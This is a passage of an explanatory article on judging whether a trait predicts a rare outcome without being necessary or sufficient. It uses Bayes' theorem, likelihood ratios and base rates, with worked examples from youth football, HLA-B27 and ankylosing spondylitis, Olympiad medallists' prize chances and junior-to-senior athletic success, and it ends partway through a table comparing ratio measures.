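# Judging whether a trait predicts a rare outcome when it is neither necessary nor sufficient

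## What it means to predict an outcome without being necessary or sufficient

A predictor is an observable feature that helps someone estimate something unknown, usually a future outcome. Doctors, admissions officers, talent scouts and insurers all use predictors, often for rare outcomes such as a particular cancer, a career in professional sport or a major scientific prize. Often, a trait makes a rare outcome many times more likely even though most people with the trait never reach the outcome and some people without the trait do. Judging such a trait takes only counting and a little probability theory, but it is easy to confuse several proportions that come from the same data and can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

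### The table of counts

In an invented example, a region has 10,000 footballers aged fourteen, and its coaches pick 400 of them for a regional squad. Ten years later, 20 of the 10,000 play professionally, including 12 who were in the squad and 8 who were not. The squad place is the trait, T, and the professional career is the outcome, O. Each player falls into one of four cells.

| | Turned professional (O) | Did not (not-O) | Total |
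|---|---|---|---|
| In the squad (T) | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Not in the squad (not-T) | 8 | 9,592 | 9,600 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* of the outcome is its share of the whole population, 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%. The trait's base rate is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. Both rates depend on the *reference class*, the population being counted, which here is fourteen-year-old footballers in one region. Both would be lower among all the region's fourteen-year-olds.

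The *conditional probability* of O given T is the fraction of people with the trait who reached the outcome. The formal definition, P(O given T) = P(O and T) / P(T), gives the same fraction. Here P(O and T) is 12/10,000, or 0.0012, and P(T) is 400/10,000, or 0.04. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 10,000 and leaves 12/400, or 0.03.

That 3% is the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with the trait who reach the outcome. The *sensitivity*, P(T given O), is the share of people with the outcome who have the trait, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The *false positive rate*, P(T given not-O), is the share of people without the outcome who have the trait, which is 388 out of 9,980, or 3.9%. (Medical papers more often give the specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, here 96.1%.) The false positive rate is easily confused with the 97% of squad members who failed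 to turn professional, but that figure is a share of the 400 squad members, not of the 9,980 non-professionals.

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of turning professional are 20 to 9,980 (1 to 499) in the whole region and 12 to 388 (about 1 to 32) in the squad. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal for rare events, but the distinction matters because the likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by false positive rate) multiplies odds, not probabilities.

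The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real counts. Of roughly 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, a base rate of 0.87%. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died. Being 75 or older therefore had a positive predictive value of 8.2% for death within the year and a sensitivity of 57%. Old age predicts death, but it was not sufficient for death that year, since about 92% of the older group survived, or necessary, since 43% of the people who died were younger than 75.

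The 57% and 8.2% differ only because the two groups differ in size. Both fractions have the same numerator, 1.36 million, but there were about seven times as many people over 75 as deaths. A trait much more common than the outcome cannot have a high positive predictive value, however good it is in other respects. The mismatch is larger in the football example, with 400 squad members and 20 professionals. Even if all 20 had come from the squad, the positive predictive value would have been only 20 out of 400, or 5%.

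### Necessary and sufficient conditions as empty cells

A trait is *necessary* for an outcome when no one reaches the outcome without it, and *sufficient* when everyone with it reaches the outcome. Each condition requires one cell of the table to be 0. If a squad place were necessary for a professional career, the 8 in the lower left would be 0 and the sensitivity would be 100%. If it were sufficient, the 388 in the upper right would be 0, the positive predictive value would be 100% and the false positive rate would be 0. If it were both, both cells would be 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of the traditional definition of a Cockney, under which being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient.

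On the standard logical account, necessity and sufficiency are converses, so "T is necessary for O" means the same as "O is sufficient for T". When the table's lower-left cell is empty, its row shows that nobody without the trait reached the outcome, and its column shows that everybody who reached the outcome had the trait.

With the totals fixed at 400 squad members and 20 professionals, the trait's predictive value depends on how many of the professionals came from the squad. If squad members did no better than anyone else, 4% of the 20 would come from the squad, which is 0.8 of a player. If all 20 came from it, the trait would be necessary. It could not be sufficient, because at most 20 of the 400 squad members could turn professional. With any whole number from 1 to 19, squad members are therefore more likely than others to turn professional, but membership is neither necessary nor sufficient.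 At 1, squad members turn professional at a rate of 0.25%, against 0.20% for everyone else, so membership is barely informative. At 19, the rates are 4.75% and 0.01%, and squad members are 456 times as likely to turn professional.

If the size of the trait group can vary as well, the range is wider still:

| Trait | T and O | T, not-O | Not-T, O | Not-T, not-O | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
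|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, very weak | 1 | 399 | 19 | 9,581 | 0.25% | 5% |
| Neither, the squad example | 12 | 388 | 8 | 9,592 | 3% | 60% |
| Neither, nearly perfect | 19 | 1 | 1 | 9,979 | 95% | 95% |
| Necessary, and everyone has it | 20 | 9,980 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Sufficient, and one person has it | 1 | 0 | 19 | 9,980 | 100% | 5% |

Having a pulse (fourth row) is necessary for a career in professional football but predicts nothing, because all 10,000 players have one. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the standard account, any true statement is a necessary condition for every statement. The trait in the last row guarantees the outcome, but 19 of the 20 people who reach the outcome lack the trait. Meeting one of the two conditions therefore doesn't make a trait useful, and the trait in the third row is a useful predictor even though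 it meets neither.

The four cells of the table are *a* (T and O), *b* (T, not-O), *c* (not-T, O) and *d* (not-T, not-O). People with the trait reach the outcome more often than people without it exactly when *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*. Necessity means *c* = 0 and sufficiency means *b* = 0. Either one makes *b* × *c* zero, so the association is positive as long as neither *a* nor *d* is zero (*d* is zero in the pulse example). In every other positive association, *b* and *c* are both above zero, and *b* × *c* can be anywhere from just under *a* × *d* to a tiny fraction of it. If the trait makes the outcome less likely, its absence is the predictor, and the same test applies with the rows swapped.

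Calling a trait "neither necessary nor sufficient" means that *b* and *c* are both above zero, which takes only one person in each cell. The label doesn't show how strongly the trait predicts the outcome, which depends on how the two products compare.

A trait that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome can still be a cause of it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is, at a minimum, an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, where other sets would also have sufficed. For a young footballer, one such set might be a squad place, sound knees and a club with a vacancy. The squad place alone doesn't guarantee the outcome, and a late developer can reach it without one.

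### Raising a probability and making something probable

Squad membership can strongly predict a professional career even though 97% of squad members don't turn professional. This is possible because "predicts", like "confirms" and "is evidence for", can refer to two different relations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished them in his 1962 preface to *Logical Foundations of Probability*. *Firmness* is how probable a claim is, given the evidence, and *increase in firmness* is how much the evidence raised that probability. Carnap's book is almost entirely about firmness, as Fitelson notes in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, but a statement that a trait predicts an outcome is usually about the increase.

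Specialists have also confused the two. According to Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, Carl Hempel's classic conditions for confirmation did so, as did the first edition of Carnap's book. Karl Popper pointed out Carnap's mistake, and Carnap acknowledged it. Salmon adds that one piece of favorable evidence after another can raise a hypothesis's probability, yet that probability can still level off at, say, one quarter.

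A trait can strongly predict a rare outcome even when it is far from necessary or sufficient. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million reach the outcome, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that 5,000 people have the trait, including 50 of those 100. The probability of the outcome given the trait is then 50 in 5,000, or 1 in 100. This is a hundred times the base rate, a very large effect by most standards. Yet the trait is not sufficient, because 4,950 of the 5,000 people who have it don't reach the outcome, and it is not necessary, because half of the people who reach the outcome don't have it.

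Given the trait, the odds of the outcome rise from 1:9,999 to 1:99, a factor of 101. Reaching even odds would take another factor of 99, so on a multiplicative scale this strong predictor gets about halfway there.

Learning that a person has the trait lowers the probability that they will *not* reach the outcome from 99.99% to 99%. The trait is therefore evidence against a claim that remains nearly certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates this with a rare disease: a positive test can raise the probability of the disease but leave it low, so the absence of the disease becomes less probable but remains likely. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, gives the more extreme example of the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads 1,000 times in a row. Heads on the first toss doubles the probability of the hypothesis but leaves it close to zero. Maher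 thinks the ordinary word "confirms" matches neither of Carnap's relations. That seems right, and is a good reason to give the two probabilities instead of using the word.

Giving both probabilities also avoids disagreement about how large a rise is, since it can be measured as a ratio or a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* describes a patient with a severe headache, muscle aches and fatigue, who might have Lyme disease (3% of such patients) or influenza (about 27%). Learning that the patient also has a fever raises the probability of Lyme disease to about 13% and of influenza to about 89%. Lyme disease has the larger rise by ratio (4.2-fold against 3.3-fold), but influenza has the larger rise by difference (over 60 percentage points against about 10) and is the only one of the two that becomes probable.

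When evidence raises the probability of an outcome, the final probability depends on the initial one. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, applies one test, with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 10%, at two clinics. At the first, 1% of patients have the disease, and a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having it. At the second, 25% have the disease, and the chance after a positive result is 74%. The test is equally good at both clinics, but a positive result makes the disease probable only at the second.

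### Prediction and causation

None of these numbers depends on why squad members do better. Being in the squad may cause professional careers, for instance through better coaching. It may share a cause with them, if the talent that impresses regional selectors also impresses club scouts later. Or it may be an earlier stage of the same process, just as typing "Lew" predicts typing "Lewis" because it is part of the same act, not a separate cause (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020). The positive predictive value is 3% in all three cases. A shared cause can make a strong predictor by itself. In an example of Hans Reichenbach's from the same entry, a theatre troupe's leading man and leading lady each fall ill on 17% of nights, partly because they sometimes eat the same tainted food. Her illness has no effect on him, yet on nights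 when she is ill, the probability that he is ill too is 43%. A predictor has to provide a reason to expect the outcome, which need not be the reason it happens. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, since extra squad places will help players if coaching caused the success but may do nothing for them if the selectors were only spotting talent. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) finds that researchers in many disciplines conflate explanation with prediction, building models to explain and assuming that a model which explains well will also predict well.

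## Choosing the question and finding the base rates

Claims about predictors rarely come with a table of counts. People say that champions usually have some trait, or that people with the trait become champions, and they often treat these as one claim. Anyone who wants to test such a claim must first turn it into a conditional probability and specify its direction, population, outcome and period.

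### Restating a loose claim

According to the International Monetary Fund's *The Talent Equation* (2025), half of Fields Medal winners had earlier competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Fields Medal is the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and the IMO is an annual contest for high-school students to which each country sends up to six people. If the trait (T) is competing in the IMO and the outcome (O) is winning the medal, this figure is P(T given O), the share of winners who had competed. A university deciding whether to admit an Olympiad contestant needs P(O given T), the share of contestants who go on to win.

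The claim also doesn't specify a time period. The Fields Medal has a 90-year history (Howlett, 2026, *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals*), but the IMO began only in 1959. At first only Eastern European countries took part. The United States joined in 1974 and China in 1985. The earliest medalists had no Olympiad to enter, so the figure of one half probably describes recent winners. A complete version would read: "Of the people who won a Fields Medal between year A and year B, half had competed in at least one IMO."

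*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) gives the opposite rate, the share of IMO contestants who become Fields medallists. Of the 4,710 people whose last IMO fell between 1981 and 2000, about 0.2%, or 1 in 500, won the medal. This is consistent with half of all medallists being former contestants, although the two rates differ by a factor of 250. The International Mathematical Union usually awards four Fields Medals every four years, an average of one a year. If half of the winners are former contestants, one former contestant wins every two years. The 4,710 participants amount to about 235 a year, or 470 every two years, and one winner per 470 contestants is about 0.2%.

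### How far apart the two directions can be

Ankylosing spondylitis is an inflammatory disease that mainly affects the joints of the spine and pelvis. According to a 2026 review, *Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis*, 80–95% of patients of European ancestry carry HLA-B27, a variant of an immune-system gene, compared with about 8% of white people in general. But only 5–8% of carriers ever develop the disease.

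A table of counts shows how this can happen. A 2025 genetic study, *Multi-omic insights from a multi-ancestry genome-wide meta-analysis of ankylosing spondylitis*, reports a prevalence of 0.1–0.7% in most populations. Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 people of European ancestry have ankylosing spondylitis, 8% carry the variant, and 90% of patients are carriers.

| | Has the disease (O) | Does not (not-O) | Total |
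|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier (T) | 450 | 7,550 | 8,000 |
| Not a carrier (not-T) | 50 | 91,950 | 92,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The 450 carriers with the disease make up 90% of the 500 patients but only 5.6% of the 8,000 carriers. Carriers outnumber patients 16 to 1, so the first percentage is 16 times the second.

The general formula follows from writing P(O and T), the share of people who have both, in two ways. It equals P(T given O) × P(O), and it also equals P(O given T) × P(T). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(T) gives

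P(O given T) = P(T given O) × P(O) / P(T).

By Bayes' theorem, reversing a conditional probability requires the base rates of both the trait and the outcome, or at least their ratio. The probability of the outcome given the trait equals the probability of the trait given the outcome only if the trait and the outcome are equally common or never occur together.

The formula also helps explain why published figures for HLA-B27 disagree. The estimated share of carriers who develop the disease is 1–5% in the genetic study, 5–8% in the 2026 review, and 5–10% in another 2025 paper, *HLA-B27 Status in Rheumatic Diseases*. If 8% of people and 90% of patients are carriers, then 1.1% of carriers have the disease when its prevalence is 0.1%, and 7.9% do when its prevalence is 0.7%. Uncertainty about how common the disease is could therefore account for most of the disagreement.

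Prevalence cancels out of the ratio between carriers' risk and non-carriers' risk. In the table, 50 of 92,000 non-carriers (0.05%) have the disease, so carriers are about 100 times as likely to have it. *HLA-B27 Status in Rheumatic Diseases* gives a range of 50–100 times. A December 2025 review, *Significance and challenges of immunopharmacogenomics*, gives 20–50 times, but it also reports that 90–95% of patients and 6–8% of the general population carry the variant. Those shares imply a ratio of at least 100. If 8% of the population carried the variant, a ratio of 50 would mean that only about 81% of patients were carriers.

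### The ceiling that the base rates set

P(T given O) cannot be greater than 1. Putting 1 in its place in the formula gives the highest value that P(O given T) can take:

P(O given T) ≤ P(O) / P(T).

Suppose 10% of people have a trait and 0.1% reach an outcome. Among 100,000 people, 10,000 have the trait and 100 reach the outcome. Even if the trait is necessary, so that all 100 have it, they are only 1% of the people with the trait. A trait could give a 50% chance of this outcome only if no more than 0.2% of people had it.

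Dividing both sides by P(O) shows that a trait can multiply the base rate by at most 1/P(T). A trait that 10% of people have can raise the probability of any outcome at most tenfold. In the example, 8% of people carry HLA-B27, so the trait can raise the probability at most 12.5 times. It actually raises the probability about 11 times, from 0.5% to 5.6%. The difference between carriers and non-carriers is larger, at a hundredfold, because the general population includes the carriers, who account for 90% of its cases, so its rate is far above the rate for non-carriers.

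Checking a claim against the ceiling requires only two base rates, not a study of the trait. If 8% of people carry HLA-B27 and 10% of carriers fall ill, sick carriers alone make up 0.8% of the population, which is above the disease's prevalence range of 0.1–0.7%. If only 6% are carriers, sick carriers make up 0.6%, which is just within the range. The upper end of the 5–10% estimate therefore requires a population with an unusually high rate of disease or few carriers. This check is approximate, because prevalence includes only people who have the disease now, while the 10% includes carriers who *ever* develop it. The disease typically begins between the ages of 18 and 45, so any population includes some children and young adults who will develop it later.

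If the trait is rarer than the outcome, the ceiling is above 100% and has no effect. The base rates instead limit the sensitivity to at most P(T) / P(O). If the football coaches had picked a squad of 10 players instead of 400, they could have included at most half of the 20 future professionals, even with perfect judgment.

### Which population to count

Every person belongs to many populations, each with its own base rate. A man who carries HLA-B27 and whose brother has ankylosing spondylitis belongs to the general population, but also to the groups of men, HLA-B27 carriers, and siblings of patients. Men get the disease about twice as often as women. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the *reference class problem*.

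The philosopher Alan Hájek separates the reference class problem into a metaphysical and an epistemological version. The metaphysical problem is what the man's probability of disease really is. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek answers that probability is fundamentally a relation between an outcome and a condition. The man has one probability of disease given that he is a carrier and another given that he is a patient's brother, and no further fact makes either one *the* probability. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities should guide someone's beliefs and decisions. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, and argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning, so changing the definition of probability does not avoid it.

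Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but there may be no statistics for the class that fits the man best, male carriers with an affected brother. The rate for that class can't be calculated from only the rate for carriers and the rate for brothers of affected people. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed that courts compare the classes put forward by the two sides, using statistical methods for choosing between models. According to a University of Kent blog post, this at least lets lawyers choose consistently. The post also raises the question of whether medicine could develop something similar.

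A simpler rule is enough for most practical purposes. The analyst starts with the people a decision must be made about, as they are when the decision is due. The analyst then narrows the group by any known feature that substantially changes the outcome rate, stopping while the group still contains enough people who reached the outcome to give a stable rate. The next step is to repeat the calculation with the next wider group. If the result hardly changes, the choice of group doesn't matter much. If it changes a lot, the analyst reports both results and names both groups.

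The rule excludes features that nobody can know yet. A coach choosing fourteen-year-olds cannot use the success rate of squad members who were still playing at eighteen, because the coach does not know which of the fourteen-year-olds will still be playing then.

### Keeping the numbers in one population

The base rate and the likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by false positive rate) must come from the same population. In Vrieze's example of two clinics, the base rates differed but the test worked equally well at both. With HLA-B27, the test's performance also varies between populations. *Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis* reports that about 48% of African American patients carry the variant, compared with 80–95% of patients of European ancestry. Among African Americans overall, about 2% carry it.

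Because the disease is rare, the carrier rate among people without it is close to the rate in the whole population. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is therefore about 48/2, or 24, for African Americans, and about 12 for the people of European ancestry in the table. Dividing the European sensitivity of 90% by the African American carrier rate of 2% would give 45, which is wrong for both groups. A negative result is also weaker evidence against the disease in African Americans, since about half of those who have it would test negative.

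A correct ratio can also mislead when someone applies it to the wrong base rate. The 2025 genetic study gives the risk for a patient's sibling as 82 times the risk in the general population. That is a risk of 8.2% if the prevalence is 0.1%, but 41% if the prevalence is 0.5%. Both prevalences are within the published range, but the ratio applies to the one the researchers used to calculate it.

The trait also needs a fixed definition. Two subtypes of HLA-B27, B27:06 and B27:09, appear to carry little risk, or much less than other subtypes, in the populations where they are most common. For prediction, a carrier in one of those populations may therefore have a different trait from a carrier in northern Europe.

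### The Olympiad studies

Research on Olympiad medallists shows how much these choices can change a headline figure. Agarwal and Gaule's best-known result is that an IMO gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top-ten mathematics programme. They compared 145 gold medallists *who had earned a PhD in mathematics* with 9,049 people who had earned one at a top-ten school between 1990 and 2010. The comparison is demanding because the second group had already passed one of the hardest selections in the field.

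It does not, however, give the chance for a teenager who has just won a gold medal. About 8% of the 4,710 participants, or some 377 people, won gold, and the 145 with a mathematics PhD are only about 38% of them. If nobody without a mathematics PhD won a Fields Medal, the chance for all gold medallists was about 38% of the chance for those with a PhD, or roughly 19 times the chance for a top-ten graduate instead of 50 times. The figure of 50 suits someone hiring new PhDs, and 19 suits someone awarding scholarships to school-leavers. Both figures are based on only a few Fields medallists.

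Changing the comparison group can have a much larger effect. Roughly 125 million people were born each year when these contestants were born, and about one person a year wins a Fields Medal. An IMO participant with a 1 in 500 chance of winning is therefore about 250,000 times as likely to win as a randomly chosen person. "Fifty times as likely" and "250,000 times as likely" both describe success at the Olympiad, and readers can interpret either figure only if they know the comparison group.

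People who repeat a figure often change the comparison group. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, keeps the factor of fifty but compares gold medallists with "an average MIT or Cambridge Ph.D. holder". Most people with PhDs from those universities earned them in subjects other than mathematics and have almost no chance of winning a mathematics prize, so the correct factor would be much higher.

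*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) later used a wider trait and a wider outcome. It compared 21,243 medallists from five International Science Olympiads (mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology) with 813,481 people who had been undergraduates at ten leading universities, including Caltech, Harvard and Cambridge. The outcome was winning any of 126 scientific awards between 2010 and 2023. About 1 in 4,150 of the former undergraduates had won one. A newer version (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) has considerably higher figures for medallists.

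| | Agarwal and Gaule, 2020 | Agarwal and colleagues, 2024 draft | Agarwal and colleagues, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | IMO gold, among people with a mathematics PhD | Medal in any of five Olympiads | Medal in an International Science Olympiad |
| Comparison group | PhD graduates of top-ten mathematics programmes | Former undergraduates of ten leading universities | Graduates of top universities |
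| Outcome | Fields Medal | Any of 126 awards | The most prestigious science prizes |
| How many times as likely | 50 | About 10 | 20 |
| Share of prizes won by people with an Olympiad record | Not estimated | 5% | 10% |
| Share of IMO gold medallists who win a major prize | Not estimated | 1 in 56 (1.8%) | 3 in 100 |

On the 2025 figures, Olympiad medallists win 10% of the prizes, and 3% of IMO gold medallists win one. The first figure covers medallists of every grade in several subjects and the second covers only gold medallists in mathematics, so they are not P(medal | prize) and P(prize | medal) for the same kind of medal. Still, they show that a medal is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning a prize. The IMO awards about 50 gold medals a year, so a 3% success rate works out to one or two future prizewinners among each year's gold medallists.

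The factor of 20 needs more caution than the factor of 50. The comparison group in the 2024 draft is all former undergraduates of the ten universities, including those who studied history or law, whereas Olympiad medallists have already shown talent for and interest in a science. If 40% of the undergraduates had studied science or mathematics, and they had won all the prizes, their success rate would be 2.5 times that of the whole group. A twentyfold advantage over the whole group would then be an eightfold advantage over those students. The eightfold figure is still large, and it is a better guide for a science department choosing between applicants.

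The draft's two counts also cover slightly different periods, 1980 to 2009 for university enrolment and 1980 to 2003 for Olympiad competition. The youngest students had less time to win a prize by 2023, which makes the universities look somewhat worse. The 1 in 56 figure is also not a lifetime chance, because many of those gold medallists were still in their late thirties or forties when the count ended.

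Between the two versions, the share of prizes doubled from 5% to 10%, and the advantage over university graduates from 10 to 20 times. The 2025 abstract doesn't explain the change, but a longer list of prizes that favoured everyone equally cannot be the reason, because the implied rate for MIT undergraduates stayed the same. The 2024 version put the success rate for IMO gold medallists at roughly 1 in 50, or 40 times the MIT rate, which implies that about 1 in 2,000 MIT undergraduates won a prize. The 2025 version put it at 3 in 100, or 60 times the MIT rate, which again implies about 1 in 2,000.

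A different mix of prizes could explain a higher share for Olympiad participants. In the 2024 draft, IMO participants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, while participants in any of the five Olympiads won only about 2% of the prizes in other fields. If half of the prizes had been for mathematics, the same people would have won about 7% of the total instead of 5%. A later period, which would give more medallists time to win, or better matching of names could also explain a higher share.

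Choosing the prizes takes considerable judgement. For a separate study, *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) screened about 2,700 prizes and selected the 99 most prestigious, using published lists, expert surveys, winners' citations and Wikipedia page views. They found that mathematics and physics have many top prizes for their size, while computer science and engineering have few. An outcome defined as winning a major prize will therefore miss more of the achievement in computing than in mathematics. Vitalik Buterin, who won a bronze medal at the informatics Olympiad and later created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would not count as reaching the outcome unless he also won a listed prize. The 2025 abstract describes gold medallists as 60 times more likely than MIT alumni "to produce scientific discoveries". This widens the outcome without new data, because the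 study counted prizes and many discoveries never win one.

The contestant's country also matters. Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO participants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than participants from high-income countries with the same score. A single success rate for all contestants is therefore likely to be too high for those from low-income countries and too low for those from high-income countries, at least for careers in mathematics. How much the lack of an Olympiad record counts against someone also depends on the country. When Agarwal and Gaule wrote, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team, so the lack of a record was no evidence against their students.

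## Computing how far the trait should move the estimate

Without other information about a person, the best estimate of their chance of reaching the outcome is the base rate. Learning that they have the trait should move that estimate, and Bayes' theorem determines how far. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, because the update is then a single multiplication.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The previous section gave Bayes' theorem for the probability that someone with the trait reaches the outcome:

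P(O given T) = P(T given O) × P(O) / P(T).

The same theorem gives the probability that they don't:

P(not-O given T) = P(T given not-O) × P(not-O) / P(T).

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(T):

P(O given T) / P(not-O given T) = [P(T given O) / P(T given not-O)] × [P(O) / P(not-O)].

The left side is the odds of the outcome for people with the trait, and the last bracket is the odds for the whole population. The bracket between them is the *likelihood ratio* for having the trait, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. In words,

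odds with the trait = likelihood ratio × base-rate odds.

In the football example, the region has 20 future professionals and 9,980 other players. The squad includes 60% of the future professionals but just 3.9% of the others, which is 12 future professionals and 388 others. Looking only at the squad therefore multiplies the ratio of future professionals to others by about 15, because 60 divided by 3.9 is about 15.

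*A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Significance, 2025) applies the formula to breast cancer screening. About 0.5% of women at a routine screening have cancer, so the base-rate odds are 0.5 to 99.5, or 1 to 199. The test detects 85% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 85/10, or 8.5. Multiplying the base-rate odds by 8.5 gives odds of 8.5 to 199. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8.5/(8.5 + 199), or about 4%.

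The article also gives a rule of thumb from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. If the base rate is lower than both the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome who lack the trait), a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. Correct positives make up P(O) × sensitivity of the population, and false positives make up false positive rate × P(not-O). Under the rule's conditions, P(O) is smaller than the false positive rate and the sensitivity is smaller than P(not-O), so the first product is smaller than the second.

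Even perfect sensitivity may not be enough when the base rate is low. If a warning sign preceded every major earthquake, most of its alarms would still be false unless its false positive rate were no higher than the chance of one striking a given city in a given week, which is far below 1%. According to the article, nothing seismologists know about rock under stress makes such a low rate plausible.

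### Updating when the trait is absent

The lack of a trait is also evidence, and it has its own likelihood ratio:

P(not-T given O) / P(not-T given not-O) = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate).

For the screening test, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 15/90, or one-sixth, so a negative result lowers the odds of cancer from 1:199 to 1:1,194. In the HLA-B27 example, lacking the variant has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, which divides the odds of ankylosing spondylitis by about nine.

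The probabilities for people with and without the trait, weighted by the sizes of the two groups, must average to the base rate. So if having the trait raises the estimate, lacking it must lower it. Because few people have a rare trait, it can raise the estimate a great deal for them while barely lowering it for everyone else.

A necessary or sufficient trait gives one of these two ratios an extreme value. If the trait is necessary, the sensitivity is 100% and the likelihood ratio for lacking it is 0. Multiplying the base-rate odds by 0 always gives 0, so a person without the trait cannot succeed. If the trait is sufficient, the false positive rate is 0, the likelihood ratio for having it is infinite, and a person with the trait is certain to succeed. If the trait is neither, both ratios are finite and above zero, so having or lacking it can change the odds but can't make success certain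 or impossible.

A necessary trait can still be uninformative when it is present. For example, all 10,000 young footballers have a pulse, so the likelihood ratio for having one is 1.

### From junior to senior championships

In their Science review *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined data on more than 34,000 elite adult performers in sport, science, music and chess. In sport, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did not do so as seniors, and 72% of international-level seniors had not reached that level as juniors. Both figures make junior success look like a poor predictor, but the review also gives an odds ratio of 49.43 for junior success, which makes it look like an excellent one.

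All three figures can be true of one population, and together they determine the proportions of its table. For every athlete who reached international level at both ages, 4.56 (82/18) reached it only as juniors and 2.57 (72/28) only as seniors. The odds ratio is *a* × *d* / (*b* × *c*), so if *a* is 1, then *d*, the number who reached it at neither age, must be 49.43 × 4.56 × 2.57, or about 579. Scaling these four numbers up to 100,000 athletes gives this table.

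| Reconstruction, not observed counts | International senior (O) | Not (not-O) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| International junior (T) | 170 | 776 | 946 |
| Not (not-T) | 438 | 98,616 | 99,054 |
| Total | 608 | 99,392 | 100,000 |

The 100,000 athletes in the table are hypothetical. The 82% comes from studies that followed juniors forward, the 72% from studies that traced seniors back, and the odds ratio is an average over seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes. The samples cover different sports, countries and ages. International juniors make up 0.95% of the athletes in the table, which is consistent with the review's figure of less than 1%, and that figure was not used to build the table.

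The sensitivity is 170/608, or 28%, and the false positive rate is 776/99,392, or 0.78%. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 36 for having competed internationally as a junior. The ratio for not having done so is 72.0%/99.2%, or about 0.73.

The base rate of reaching international level as a senior is about 0.6%, or odds of 608 to 99,392 (about 1 to 163). For an international junior, multiplying those odds by 36 gives about 1 to 4.6, a probability of 18%. For anyone else, multiplying those odds by 0.73 gives about 1 to 225, or 0.44%.

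The 18% is just the other side of the 82% failure rate, so the calculation did not discover it. What the reconstruction adds is the starting point. A failure rate of 82% sounds damning until it is set beside the 99.4% for athletes in general. The starting point is also the least certain part, because it depends on the odds ratio. If the true odds ratio were 30, the base rate would be about 1.0% and the likelihood ratio about 22. If it were 80, they would be about 0.4% and 58. In each case junior success is strong evidence, and in each case most international juniors still fail. (Whether an 18% chance justifies a place in a training program depends on what the place costs and who else could have it.)

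The 72% figure mostly measures how far the absence of junior success should move the estimate. Almost nobody who misses the outcome has the trait, so the denominator of the ratio for lacking it is close to 1, and the ratio is close to 72%. For any rare trait, the ratio for lacking it is similarly close to the share of people with the outcome who lack the trait. Since most senior internationals were not junior internationals, there is good reason not to write off a seventeen-year-old who has missed the junior championships. But this fact is of very little use in estimating the chances of one who competed in them.

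The estimate depends considerably on age. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two Disparate Populations* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, separated the junior age categories. Of international-level athletes in the oldest category, ages 17 to 19 in most sports, 25.3% reached international level as seniors. The figure was 10.8% for the next category down and 6.0% for the one below that. The 18% averages over a mix of ages, so a coach who knows the athlete's age group should start from that group's figure. Publication bias may also have inflated the juniors' success rates. Among studies that followed juniors forward in time, the success rate over all competition levels was 33.8% in published studies and 23.7% in unpublished ones.

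### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Instead of either likelihood ratio, studies often report a *risk ratio* or an *odds ratio*, both of which compare people with the trait to people without it.

The risk ratio divides one group's outcome rate by the other's. For the championship data it is 18.0% / 0.442%, or about 41. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, which gives (170/776) / (438/98,616), or about 49.

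The odds ratio is also the likelihood ratio for having the trait divided by the likelihood ratio for lacking it. The odds with the trait are the first of these times the base-rate odds, and the odds without it are the second times the base-rate odds. Dividing cancels the base-rate odds and leaves 35.8/0.726, or 49.3. (The small difference from the published 49.43 comes from rounding to whole athletes.)

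Each measure has its own starting point:

| Measure | Value | What it multiplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, trait present | 36 | Odds in the whole population (608 to 99,392) | Odds with the trait (170 to 776) |
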